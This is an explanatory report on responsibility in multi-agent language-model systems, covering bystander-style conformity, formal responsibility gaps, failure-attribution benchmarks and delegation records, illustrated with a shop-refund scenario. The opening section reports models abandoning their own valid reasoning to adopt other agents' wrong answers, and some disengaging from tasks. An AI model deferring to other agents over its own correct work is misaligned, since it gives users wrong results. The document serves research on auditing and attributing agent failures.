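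With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on GAIA, from 100% to 23% on SWE-bench, and from 98% to 9% on Multi-Challenge. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell as low as 59%. The number of auditors did not affect Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy.

Shehata and Li call this a bystander effect and compare it to social loafing, people's tendency to try less hard in a group. In diffusion of responsibility, an agent does less because another could do the job, but a model could also give the wrong answer out of conformity, in which case it may do all the work and then defer to what the others have said.

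What the participants learned about the others matters more than the fact that the auditors were imaginary, since Darley and Latané's witnesses were recordings. The students in the seizure experiment couldn't tell whether anyone else had reacted, so they had no example to follow. In another 1968 experiment, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. About 75% of students reported it when alone, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. That difference could reflect diffusion, conformity or both, because the actors' calm suggested that there was no emergency.

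Shehata and Li's auditors went further by supplying a specific wrong answer, which a model had to reject to succeed. Shehata and Li acknowledge that they can't separate diffusion from conformity in this setting, and they combine the two into a single quantity called social load.

Some of their results point to conformity. In one case with two auditors, the models' written reasoning was valid 68% of the time, but their final answers were correct only 23% of the time. In many of those runs, the model had evidently done the work, which is the opposite of loafing, and then given an answer that contradicted it. In one comparison, swapping the order of two auditors raised accuracy from 37% to 61%. This fits a model deciding whose opinion to trust better than it fits diffusion, because the number of others available to do the job is the same in either order. Shehata and Li also found cases in which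 a model disengaged from the task without adopting the wrong answer, which diffusion could explain better.

They also propose a formula for how accuracy declines:

S = S₀ × e^(−(H/γ) × L)

Here S is the chance that a model sticks to its own conclusion, S₀ is that chance with no auditors, H is the difficulty of the task, γ is the model's resistance to pressure, and L is the social load. The amount each auditor adds to L depends on its position in the list, its authority and whether it is the same model as the one answering. But Shehata and Li use accuracy both to estimate S and to infer how much pressure a group exerts, so the formula has little independent support.

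The formula also needs some adjustment to fit the reported figures. If every auditor added the same pressure, a fall in accuracy from 98% to 9% with two auditors would imply about 0.25% with five, but GPT-5.4 scored 8%. The formula can fit this result if later auditors count for much less than earlier ones, but then it is little help in predicting the effect of adding another.

A better way to test for diffusion would be to tell a model that two others are checking the same refund, without giving it their answers. If the model then checked less carefully, it would be leaving work to the others. Giving it one auditor's wrong answer, and telling it that it alone makes the final decision, would measure its tendency to conform. Comparing both results with those of the same model working alone would show how much diffusion and conformity each contribute to the collapse in accuracy.

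## Responsibility gaps: when no single agent could have prevented the outcome

Suppose the shop requires both the billing agent and the policy agent to approve each refund. The shop clearly owes a customer £60, but both agents refuse to approve the refund. Each could correctly say that its own approval would have made no difference, because the other agent refused too. This is a responsibility gap, a bad outcome that no single agent could have been sure of preventing.

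### A test for responsibility

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, start from the idea that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. They call an agent counterfactually responsible for a bad outcome if the outcome happened and the agent had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. When agents act in turn, each knows what the earlier ones chose, so its action has to work only against the choices still to come.

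One of their examples is a real accident. Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light, and the lorry behind, which was too heavy to stop in time, hit his car. He could have prevented the collision by driving on, but the lorry driver could have done nothing that was certain to prevent it. By this test, which doesn't determine fault, the uncle is responsible and the lorry driver isn't, even though the uncle was trying to obey the law.

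Several agents can be responsible for the same outcome. Suppose two factories can each pollute a river, and the fish die only if both pollute it. If both do, each could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible. This is formal diffusion of responsibility. It depends on the rules of a decision, whereas behavioural diffusion depends on how agents react to one another's presence.

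A group can also produce an outcome for which no member is responsible. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance contest in which a man and a woman from each team must appear at the opening ceremony in the same colour. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume, but they forget to coordinate. Ann wears red, Bob white and Charles blue, and the judges disqualify them. None of them could have guaranteed a match without knowing what the others would wear, so there is a responsibility gap.

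Jiang and Naumov's other example of a gap has the same structure as the refused refund. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. If both refuse, and DNA evidence shows after the execution that the prisoner was innocent, neither is responsible by this test, because neither could have stopped the execution alone.

### The refund under three rules

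The table shows which agents the test makes responsible for a mishandled refund under three different rules, assuming that the agents act in turn:

| Rule | Shop wrongly withholds a refund | Shop wrongly pays a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Support, then billing, then policy may each pay or pass the request on | All three | Policy if it made the payment, otherwise nobody |
| Billing and then policy must both approve | Policy if billing had approved, otherwise nobody | Billing and policy |
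| Billing decides alone | Billing | Billing |

Under the first rule, all three agents are responsible for a withheld refund because each could have paid it. Their reasons make no difference, so Billing is responsible whether it was passing the buck or had misread the request.

A shop might reasonably accept this formal diffusion, because it comes from giving the customer three chances to get the money.

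The second rule gives the shop two checks against paying the wrong person, but creates a responsibility gap when billing refuses a valid request. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) describes a similar trade-off in the procedure for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The president must authorise the launch, and two officers must then turn keys 12 feet apart at the same time. Any of the three can prevent a launch, so all three are responsible if one happens. If the missiles should have been launched but weren't, nobody is responsible, even if one officer turned a key and the other didn't. Anyone who fears a wrongful launch much more than a missed one would accept that gap.

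### Changing the order of decisions

Having agents decide in turn can remove a gap. If Ann chooses her costume first, then Bob, then Charles, either man can match her. If the judges still disqualify the team, Bob and Charles are both responsible, so this order replaces the gap with formal diffusion. If Bob and Charles choose first and Ann last, only Ann can guarantee a match, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified.

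Having the governor and the board decide in turn doesn't remove the responsibility gap in the clemency case. If the board goes first and refuses, the governor can't save the prisoner. The board isn't responsible either, because the governor might have refused even with the board's support. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed if the governor goes first. The last dancer can always put things right, but whoever decides second on clemency can't undo a refusal. To remove the gap in the shop, the developer would have to change the agents' authority, for example by letting the policy agent overrule the billing agent's refusals.

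Having the agents act in turn also cannot remove formal diffusion that exists when they all act at once. Each factory can save the fish without knowing what the other will do, so it can still save them if it does know.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures an agent's responsibility for an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. If k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's choice decided the outcome, the agent's responsibility is 1/(k + 1). An agent whose choice was not a cause of the outcome has a responsibility of 0.

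When billing and policy both refuse the refund, the calculation for billing goes as follows:

1. If only billing changed its answer, the customer would still get nothing, so billing's choice doesn't yet decide the outcome.
2. If policy's answer were an approval instead, the customer would get the money if billing approved and not if it refused. Billing's choice would now decide the outcome.
3. This took one change, so k = 1, and billing's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

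The same calculation gives policy a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

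The two accounts can give very different results:

| Case | Responsible by the counterfactual test | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three agents could pay, and none does | All three | 1 each |
| Two agents must approve, and both refuse | Nobody | 1/2 each |
| Two agents must approve at the same time, and only billing refuses | Nobody | 1 for billing, 0 for policy |

In the last case, only billing's refusal stopped the refund. The counterfactual test still doesn't make billing responsible, because policy might have refused too, and billing couldn't have known otherwise. Chockler and Halpern's measure starts from what policy actually did, so it is more useful for explaining why a particular refund failed.

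Three agents can each have a degree of responsibility of 1, so the degrees are not shares of a total. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) instead divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each member adds to the group across every order in which the members could join. Three interchangeable agents would each get a third of the responsibility.

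A low degree of responsibility can also be misleading. If a refund needs approval from ten agents and all ten refuse, each agent's degree of responsibility is only 1/10. The shop could make every agent look less responsible by adding approvers, though this would make valid refunds harder to get.

### Elected dictatorships

Naumov and Tao studied yes-or-no decisions in which every agent knows what has happened so far. They showed that a procedure for making such decisions has no responsibility gaps, meaning that somebody is responsible whichever answer results, if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. In an elected dictatorship, however the decision unfolds, there is a point at which one agent can guarantee either answer, though it need not be the same agent every time.

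An agent that could have guaranteed either answer could have prevented the one that occurred, so it is responsible. For the converse, suppose the procedure has no gaps, and consider the first point at which any agent can guarantee some answer. Say billing can guarantee a refusal at that point. If it couldn't also guarantee a refund, the decision could end in a refusal without anyone ever having been able to guarantee a refund, which would be a gap. So billing must be able to guarantee both answers.

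Delegating a decision doesn't remove this kind of responsibility. In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can settle an unpopular question or leave it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee either result, so none is responsible. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have decided the matter alone. This test holds delegators more responsible than the students in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment did.

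*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that avoiding formal diffusion also requires an elected dictatorship if agents act one at a time and know all the earlier moves. If there are only two agents, one of them must be able to decide alone from the start.

But an elected dictatorship can still have diffusion of responsibility. In a simplified model of the US Constitution, Congress can guarantee either result, because it can reject a bill or pass it over the president's veto. If the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

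The shop could avoid both gaps and diffusion if support sent each request to either billing or policy and the chosen agent had full authority to pay or refuse. Exactly one agent would then be responsible for each result. This works only if support can't settle requests itself and the chosen agent can't pass them on. Otherwise, an agent that could have decided a request but passed it on would share responsibility with the agent that eventually decided it.

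The theorem about gaps doesn't extend to decisions with three possible answers. Suppose the shop can give a refund, give store credit or refuse. The billing agent rules out one answer, and the policy agent picks one of the other two. There is never a gap, because the billing agent could have ruled out whichever answer the policy agent picked. But neither agent is ever free to choose among all three answers.

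The theorem's conclusion also depends on requiring someone to be responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones. Jiang and Naumov count only bad outcomes, which allows many more procedures without gaps. For example, if the only bad outcome is a withheld refund, a rule that lets any of three agents issue it has no gaps, though it is not an elected dictatorship.

### Checking a large system

A developer can check every combination of choices by hand for three agents, but 30 agents with two choices each have more than a billion combinations. A short logical formula can often describe the rules without listing them all. Jiang and Naumov studied how hard it is to check such a formula for responsibility gaps and diffusion when each agent acts once, in a fixed order.

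To show that there are no gaps, a program must establish that *for every* combination of choices that ends badly, *there is* an agent with an action that would have prevented the outcome *for every* later choice. Problems with this pattern of three alternating conditions belong to the class Π₃, and Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps is among the hardest of them. Checking for diffusion involves one fewer condition and is among the hardest problems in the class Π₂. Checking that a system has neither gaps nor diffusion is also among the hardest problems in Π₂, although it might seem at least as hard as checking for gaps alone. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no method can do any of these checks quickly for every large system.

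These results are about the worst cases, and a system with simple rules may be easy to check however many agents it has. If support sends each request to one agent that must decide it, the developer only needs to confirm that every agent that could receive a request has full authority and can't pass it on. For most companies, keeping the rules this simple is probably more practical than trying to verify complicated ones.

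The theory also assumes that every decision ends. If agents can hand requests back and forth, the theory therefore applies only when there is a limit on how many times a request can be handed on and a rule for what happens when a request reaches that limit.

### The problem of many hands

Political theorists faced a similar problem long before there were AI agents. Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible, and called this the problem of many hands. He argued for examining what each person caused and whether they acted freely and knowingly, rather than automatically blaming whoever is in charge or the group as a whole.

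The counterfactual test can leave nobody responsible for a harm. Suppose any of three agents may pay a refund, and the support agent pays a fraudster. The test makes nobody responsible, even though support made the payment, because the billing agent might have paid if support had passed the request on. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) considers the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. If the excuse works for one official, it works for every official who could have replaced the first, so nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient cause been present.

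The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they did even if they could not have done otherwise. In his example, a person who willingly does something wrong is responsible even if, unknown to them, somebody else was ready to make them do it. Researchers often attribute to Frankfurt the principle that responsibility requires having been able to do otherwise, but he stated it in order to reject it.

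Braham and van Hees's *Voids or Fragmentation* uses a weaker test that avoids much of this difficulty. A person is responsible if they contributed to an outcome and could have acted in a way that was less likely to contribute to it, even if they could not have prevented it. By this test, the billing and policy agents are both responsible for the denied refund, since each refusal was enough to block it and each agent could have approved.

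Even so, some gaps remain. Suppose two friends forget to agree on which of two cafés to meet at, and each goes to a different one. Neither could have improved their chances by choosing the other café, so neither is responsible for their failure to meet.

Braham and van Hees also prove that, in a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can avoid gaps only if different people can be responsible for different features of the same outcome. They call this fragmentation. In their example, a committee hires Ben, a theorist, after the chairman breaks a three-way tie. A member who voted for Alice, another theorist, is partly responsible for the department hiring a theorist but not for it hiring a man. Similarly, one of the shop's agents might be responsible for the amount of a refund and another for its lateness.

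*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) argues that other writers were too quick to conclude that nobody was responsible for what a group did. Describing the outcome more precisely often helps identify who was responsible. Thompson points out that it may be impossible to blame any individual for all the damage from an oil spill, but easier to find out who failed to take the usual safety precautions. In the shop example, the billing agent couldn't have guaranteed that the customer got the money, but it could have checked the account before refusing.

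### Knowledge and negligence

An agent may have been able to prevent an outcome but had no way of knowing which action would do so. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob draws one. He could have drawn the other, but he couldn't tell them apart, so it would be odd to blame him for choosing the wrong one. For cases like this, Naumov and Tao also require that the agent knew how to prevent the outcome.

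Losing information in a handoff creates new responsibility gaps. If the billing agent omits the customer's receipt, the policy agent may have permission to pay but no way to know that the shop owes the money.

Chockler and Halpern treat knowledge separately, through a degree of blame. This is an agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before it acted, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Suppose billing refuses a refund, believing there is an 80% chance that policy will approve it. Billing's degree of responsibility is 1 if policy approves and 1/2 if it refuses, so its degree of blame is

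0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9

Under this measure, an agent's degree of blame can differ from its responsibility for what actually happened. Suppose that only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets. The shooter with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. Because nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets, all ten shooters have a degree of blame of 1/10.

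Ignorance isn't always a good excuse. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. Based on what the doctor knew, the degree of blame is zero. But a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the risk and checked the patient's blood pressure, in which case the degree of blame would be high. Thompson rejects ignorance as an excuse when it is deliberate or negligent.

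It is less clear what a language-model agent should have known. A reasonable minimum is whatever its instructions told it to look up. If the policy agent was told to check for the receipt and could have found it with one tool call, not knowing about it would be a poor excuse.

### Can software be responsible?

Braham and van Hees also require a responsible person to have a minimum of autonomy, which usually means being able to act intentionally, make plans and tell right from wrong. They assume that the people in their model do. People disagree about whether language models meet this condition. Many writers use "responsibility gap" for a different problem, in which whatever caused the harm is not a moral agent. If a shop's billing agent decided every refund alone, there would be no gap in the formal sense, but there might still be one in the second sense.

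The formal results are useful even if software can't be morally responsible, because they show which agents had control over an outcome. Jiang and Naumov suggest that legal and moral responsibility for the actions of artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. Treating the owner as the responsible agent can also close a formal gap. Neither the billing agent nor the policy agent could have guaranteed the £60 refund alone, but the shop runs both and could have. If a separate payments company ran the policy agent, there would still be a gap between the two companies.

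In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for how an organisation works, as well as for what it does. After a failure, independent investigators would identify both individual mistakes and faults in the organisation's structure. Named overseers would then monitor the structure and change it, or recommend changes, where necessary. If they neglected this duty, it would be clear whom to blame for the next failure, even if many people contributed to it.

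In the shop, an overseer could be an employee who reviews refused refunds and has the authority to change the approval rules. They might not be able to guarantee that every customer gets the right answer, so they might not be responsible for any particular refund under the counterfactual test. But they would be responsible for leaving a rule in place after learning that it was blocking valid requests.

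## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Before changing any rules, an employee who reviews failed refunds has to find out what went wrong in each one. Failure attribution means using a trace to identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. Traces can run to hundreds of steps, so researchers are trying to get language models to do the reading. (Proving who authorised an action is a separate problem that needs other records.)

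### The decisive error

Most of this research defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalize this definition in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. In simplified notation, let Z(i, t) be the result the run would have had if agent i had acted correctly at step t, with 0 for success and 1 for failure. The decisive error is the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which Z(i, t) = 0.

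Suppose a customer asks the shop for a refund on 10 April, and the shop wrongly refuses:

1. Support sends the request to billing.
2. Billing looks up the payment, which cleared on 30 March, but reports the date as 3 March.
3. Policy applies the shop's 30-day limit to that date and refuses.
4. Support tells the customer.

The refusal first appears at step 3, but the policy agent applied the rule correctly to the date it had. If the billing agent had reported the right date, the customer would have got the money. Step 1 contained no mistake, so the decisive error is at step 2.

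### Loops and missing steps

The test works less well on loops. Suppose billing and policy both have permission to settle a refund, but hand it back and forth ten times until a hop limit stops them. If either agent had settled it on any of its turns, the run would have succeeded. Correcting any of the ten handoffs would therefore have been enough, and the test selects the first one only because it came first. Yet the first handoff may have been the most reasonable of the ten, since billing didn't yet know that policy would send the request back. (Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, by contrast, doesn't favour the earliest agent.)

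If conflicting instructions cause the loop, neither agent has made a mistake to correct, so the test finds no decisive error. The fault is in the instructions the developer wrote before the run.

Omissions cause a different problem, because the step that matters isn't in the trace. Suppose policy approves a refund and support tells the customer the money is coming, but nobody asks billing to pay. An investigator could blame policy for not notifying billing, or support for not checking before it replied. Either correction would have worked, so the test selects policy, which acted first, even though its only job was to rule on eligibility. Such cases are probably common, since Cemri and colleagues' list of failure modes includes failing to ask for clarification and failing to verify a result.

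### The Who&When benchmark

In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which human experts had marked the responsible agent and the decisive error. According to Wang and colleagues, a program called CaptainAgent assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, and the other 58 came from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand. The CaptainAgent runs average about 9 steps each, and the Magentic-One runs about 52.

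The experts settled on their labels over several rounds of discussion. They had to judge from the logs whether a correction would have worked, because the benchmark doesn't include the saved states needed to rerun an agent from the middle of a task.

Early methods had a language model read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly narrow the search to one half. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the original step accuracies as 25.5% and 8.8% on the two parts. Naming the agent was easier. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a model that read the whole log, without the correct answer to the task, did as follows:

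| Runs | Right agent | Right agent by guessing | Exact step | Exact step by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically assembled teams | 59.5% | 29.1% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Hand-designed team | 48.3% | 12.0% | 5.2% | 4.2% |

The model was much better than chance at naming the agent but no better than chance at naming the step. This is partly because a run has many more steps than agents.

### The best results of 2026

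*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) seems to have the highest published step accuracy on the whole of Who&When, at 52.7%. It maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reached 23.6% on LongRCA, a benchmark of much longer runs. It works backwards from the final result, following handoffs and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur, and gives the model full details only of the steps it reaches.

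The table compares each method with the same model reading the whole log at once:

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Agent, reading whole log | Agent, new method | Exact step, reading whole log | Exact step, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 62.5% | 72.3% | 17.9% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, sample of text runs | 300 (89 for agents) | 67.4% | 85.4% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 37.8% | 52.3% | 1.1% | 23.6% |

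At the end of 2026, the best methods find the exact step in about half of the Who&When failures and about a quarter of failures in runs that average 156 steps. A nearby step may be enough for somebody debugging a system, but on LongRCA the answer was within five steps of the labeled one only 36% of the time.

The high scores on Who&When Pro may partly reflect how the benchmark was built. Its 12,326 runs began as successes. *Who&When Pro* describes a program that replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then injects an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs that failed as a result. Its labels are therefore much more reliable than those based on reading a log. But artificial errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that help reveal the answer.

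The same audit examined AFTraj, which mixes injected errors with natural failures. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but only because it did better on the injected errors, which offset its worse results on the natural ones. A shop should therefore not expect 80% accuracy on its own failed refunds.

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) found that the decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early. This bias lets a method raise its score just by favouring early steps. *Structural Baselines Matter* accounts for this by reporting how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone.

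*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes another successor, TraceElephant, which also records the context each agent had at every step. This would help identify omissions. If the policy agent refused a refund for lack of a receipt, an investigator could check whether the receipt had ever reached that agent.

### Turning a log into a graph of causes

A log lists steps in order of time, but the cause of an error may be many steps earlier, with unrelated work in between. Wang and colleagues' method, CHIEF, uses a language model to reconstruct the connections:

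1. It divides the run into subtasks, using worked solutions to similar tasks as a guide, and checks the division against the log.
2. For each agent in a subtask, it records what the agent observed, thought, did and produced.
3. It draws arrows between subtasks, agents and steps. An arrow between steps records which data passed from one to the other. The other arrows describe how a mistake at one end could explain a problem at the other.
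4. For each subtask, it writes a standard for success, with a goal, preconditions, key evidence and acceptance criteria.
5. It works backwards through the subtasks, looking for any that failed to meet the standard. Within those, it looks for suspicious agents, and then suspicious steps.
6. It tries to separate causes from symptoms. If a step had good inputs and a bad output, the error started there. Otherwise, the method follows the arrows back to where the data first went wrong. It excludes mistakes that a later step corrected.

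In the refund with the wrong date, the graph would connect billing's report to policy's refusal and then to support's reply. The refusal would fail the standard for an eligibility ruling, because the payment was recent enough for a refund. Tracing the date back would lead to step 2, where billing had the right date from the payment database but reported a different one.

CHIEF also has a rule for loops. It groups the repeated steps and checks whether the planner, the agent that gives the orders, changed its approach. If the planner kept giving essentially the same order despite repeated errors, CHIEF holds it responsible. If the planner tried sensible alternatives and the agent carrying them out kept failing, CHIEF holds that agent responsible. This is a good rule when one agent directs another, but it doesn't fit the billing and policy agents, which are peers. It also can't assign responsibility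 to a developer who gave them conflicting instructions.

Given the correct answer to each task, CHIEF found the exact step that caused the failure in 52.0% of the runs by automatically assembled teams. Reading the log found it in 13.5% of those runs and CHIEF's graph alone in 24.6%, so most of the improvement came from the search and screening that follow the graph. On the hand-designed team's longer runs, CHIEF found the step in 29.3%.

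Other researchers got worse results from CHIEF. Wang and colleagues reported that it named the right agent about 77% of the time, which would be higher than Deng and colleagues' 72.3%. When Luo and colleagues reran it with two other models, also supplying the correct answers, it named the right agent in 59% and 62% of runs. Its step accuracy fell to 37% and 41% for the automatically assembled teams, and to 14% and 10% for the hand-designed team. The choice of model may explain some of the difference.

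Graphs also seem to help stronger models less. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of presenting the same logs, without supplying the answers. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the automatically assembled teams from 20.6% to 48.4%. Claude Opus 5 scored 46.4% on the raw log and 48.8% with the grouping. Opus 5 reached 55.2% when one agent built a graph for each run and another used it to decide which parts of the log to read. That is 11 more correct answers in 125 runs than with the raw log. The gain may be worthwhile, but the second agent still needed the original log. In the Sonnet 4 runs they examined, it relied on the graph alone less than 2% of the time.

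### Replaying the run

All these methods estimate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. If a system has saved its state after each step, an engineer can find out by experiment. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a procedure like this:

1. Restore the system to its state just before the suspect step.
2. Replace the agent's action with a corrected one.
3. Let the same agent continue, and record whether the task succeeds.
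4. As a comparison, go back to the same point, keep the original action, and let the agent continue from there with fresh random choices.

Replays from the same point can end differently by chance, so the shop needs to compare replays with and without the correction. Suppose it corrects billing's date and 14 of 20 replays end with a refund. With the wrong date left in place, 9 of 20 still do, because policy checks the date itself. The 14 refunds alone would therefore overstate the evidence against billing. The correction raised the success rate from 45% to 70%, but with so few replays, the 95% confidence interval for this 25-point improvement runs from about −5 to 55 points.

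Randomness also complicates the definition of a decisive error, which assumes that a correction either would or would not have made the run succeed. When outputs are random, a correction changes the probability of success, so someone has to decide how large the change must be for the error to count as decisive.

An engineer who has no correction to try can instead let the agent choose again at a suspect step, but *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that this also redraws every later random choice. Suppose policy's ruling at step 7 is effectively a coin toss. Replaying from step 2 would then change the result half the time, even if step 2 had no influence, while replaying from step 8 would never change it. The step to examine in this example is step 7, the last one from which a replay can still change the result. *Causal Agent Replay* handles this problem with what it calls a point-of-commitment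 rule.

Replays can take a lot of compute. Testing every step of a 50-step run with 20 corrected replays and 20 comparison replays per step would take 2,000 replays. Each would cover about half the run on average, so together they would use about as much compute as 1,000 full runs. In practice, engineers would first use a method that needs less compute to choose a few suspect steps.

Measured token use is lower but still large. A method called FAMAS reruns whole tasks and looks for statistical differences between the runs. According to Wang and colleagues, it used about 432,000 tokens for each of the hand-designed team's failures, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF and 22,000 for reading the log once. But it found the exact step in 41% of those failures, 12 percentage points more than CHIEF, so it could be worth the money when a failure is costly.

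*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes an approach that takes less computation. It keeps everything before a decision fixed, edits the information available to the agent, and compares only the decisions, so unrelated differences later in the run don't affect the comparison. But it would show only whether billing reports the right date, not whether the customer gets a refund.

Running the agents again doesn't guarantee the same trace, so Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, built a collection of 1,310 failed runs with the full state saved at every step. To replay its own failures, the shop would need to save state in the same way and simulate payments, or each replay could send the customer real money.

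Lu and Zhang use replays to repair failures. Their software returns to an earlier step, adds advice, and lets the agents continue for a few steps before a language model judges their progress. With GPT-5.4-mini on a set of general assistant tasks, this raised the share of tasks completed from 35.8% to 60.0%. But a successful repair may not identify the cause. Telling the policy agent to check the payment date would fix the refund even though the billing agent made the mistake. *ReplayRCA* likewise notes that an intervention can work without being at the earliest cause.

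### Where a pipeline's errors begin

A failure is easier to trace when every agent gives an answer that can be marked right or wrong. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) describes three agents that answered multiple-choice questions in sequence. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed the result and gave the final answer. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet, in eight combinations.

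Barrak blames a wrong final answer on whichever agent last turned a right answer into a wrong one. If no agent did, Barrak blames the planner. Most failures began with the planner, whose error rate ranged from 0.8% for Gemini on programming questions to 40.5% for GPT-4o on AGIEval, a set of questions from standardised exams.

Later agents seem to have repaired very little. Barrak reports repair rates between 1.27% and 10.01%, depending on the model and role, and rates of spoiling a correct answer between 0.25% and 1.90%. These percentages are easy to misread because Barrak describes them as covering all the experiments and doesn't state what they are percentages of. They correspond exactly to whole numbers of questions out of all the AGIEval questions, including those that the previous agent had already answered correctly, which needed no repair.

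Converting the percentages back into counts gives a clearer picture of the 2,104 AGIEval attempts:

| Stage | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | – | 377 |
| Executor | 377 | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 | 19 | 228 |

The final count of 228 matches the number of wrong answers implied by Barrak's accuracy figures. Executors and critics each corrected about 27% of the wrong answers they received. Later agents were therefore more useful than the published rates suggest, but they left most errors uncorrected.

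The blame rule may also make the planner look worse than it was. If a question is too hard for all three agents, the rule blames the planner because it went first. The executor might have made the same mistake without seeing the planner's answer. These models are old, and choosing one of a few answers is much simpler than running a shop, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The method also needs the correct answer to each question, which a shop usually won't have until somebody investigates.

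### How far people agree

Accuracy on these benchmarks means agreement with a label, and people don't always agree on the label. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people independently marked the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, on the same scale as Cohen's) was 0.91 on customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on programming runs, which averaged 120. In about 8% of the programming runs, no step got a majority of the votes or the label was otherwise unusable.

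Coarser questions, such as what type of problem caused a failure, are easier to answer. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people sorted failures on a software engineering benchmark by type of cause, and their agreement reached 0.929. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833. A company might therefore be able to reliably identify the kind of problem it has well before it can reliably identify the exact step that caused it.

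Careful experts can disagree about which step caused a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of an error, where the run first went wrong in a way that led to the failure, from the step that, if corrected, would have prevented the failure. If a support agent forwards a request without the receipt and a policy agent refuses it without asking for one, one expert might choose the support agent's step and another the policy agent's. A benchmark with a single label would mark one of these answers wrong.

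Arbitrary labels limit how high a meaningful score can be. Suppose two steps are equally defensible answers in 20% of runs, and the labellers choose between them arbitrarily. A perfect method would match the label in the other 80% of runs and in half of the ambiguous ones, for a score of 90%. A higher score would reflect luck or an ability to predict the labellers' habits. Benchmarks can reduce this problem by accepting more than one answer, as Who&When Pro does for some runs.

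Labels can be wrong even when every expert agrees. Three experts might all blame billing's mistaken date when policy would have refused the refund anyway for another reason. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a claim about what caused a failure requires rerunning the task with the suspected cause changed. In this case, a rerun with the correct date would still end in a refusal, so the experts would have to look for a second fault.

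## Records that link an agent's action to its principal

Rerunning a failed refund may show that the billing agent's wrong date caused the refusal, but not who allowed that agent to handle the refund or whether it agreed to complete it. An auditor or other outsider needs records that establish these facts without relying on the agents' own accounts. For every transfer, the records should show who delegated the task and to whom, what the task was, what authority came with it, and whether the receiver accepted it.

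### A trace, a grant and an acceptance

No single kind of record covers all of this:

| Record | Example from the shop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of events | Support handed request 418 to billing at 10:02 | Whether billing had permission to pay, and whether it took on the task |
| Signed grant of authority | The shop permits billing to refund up to £60 on this order until midnight | Whether billing has to do anything |
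| Acceptance of responsibility | Billing will settle request 418 by 17:00 or send it to the duty manager | Whether billing has permission to pay |

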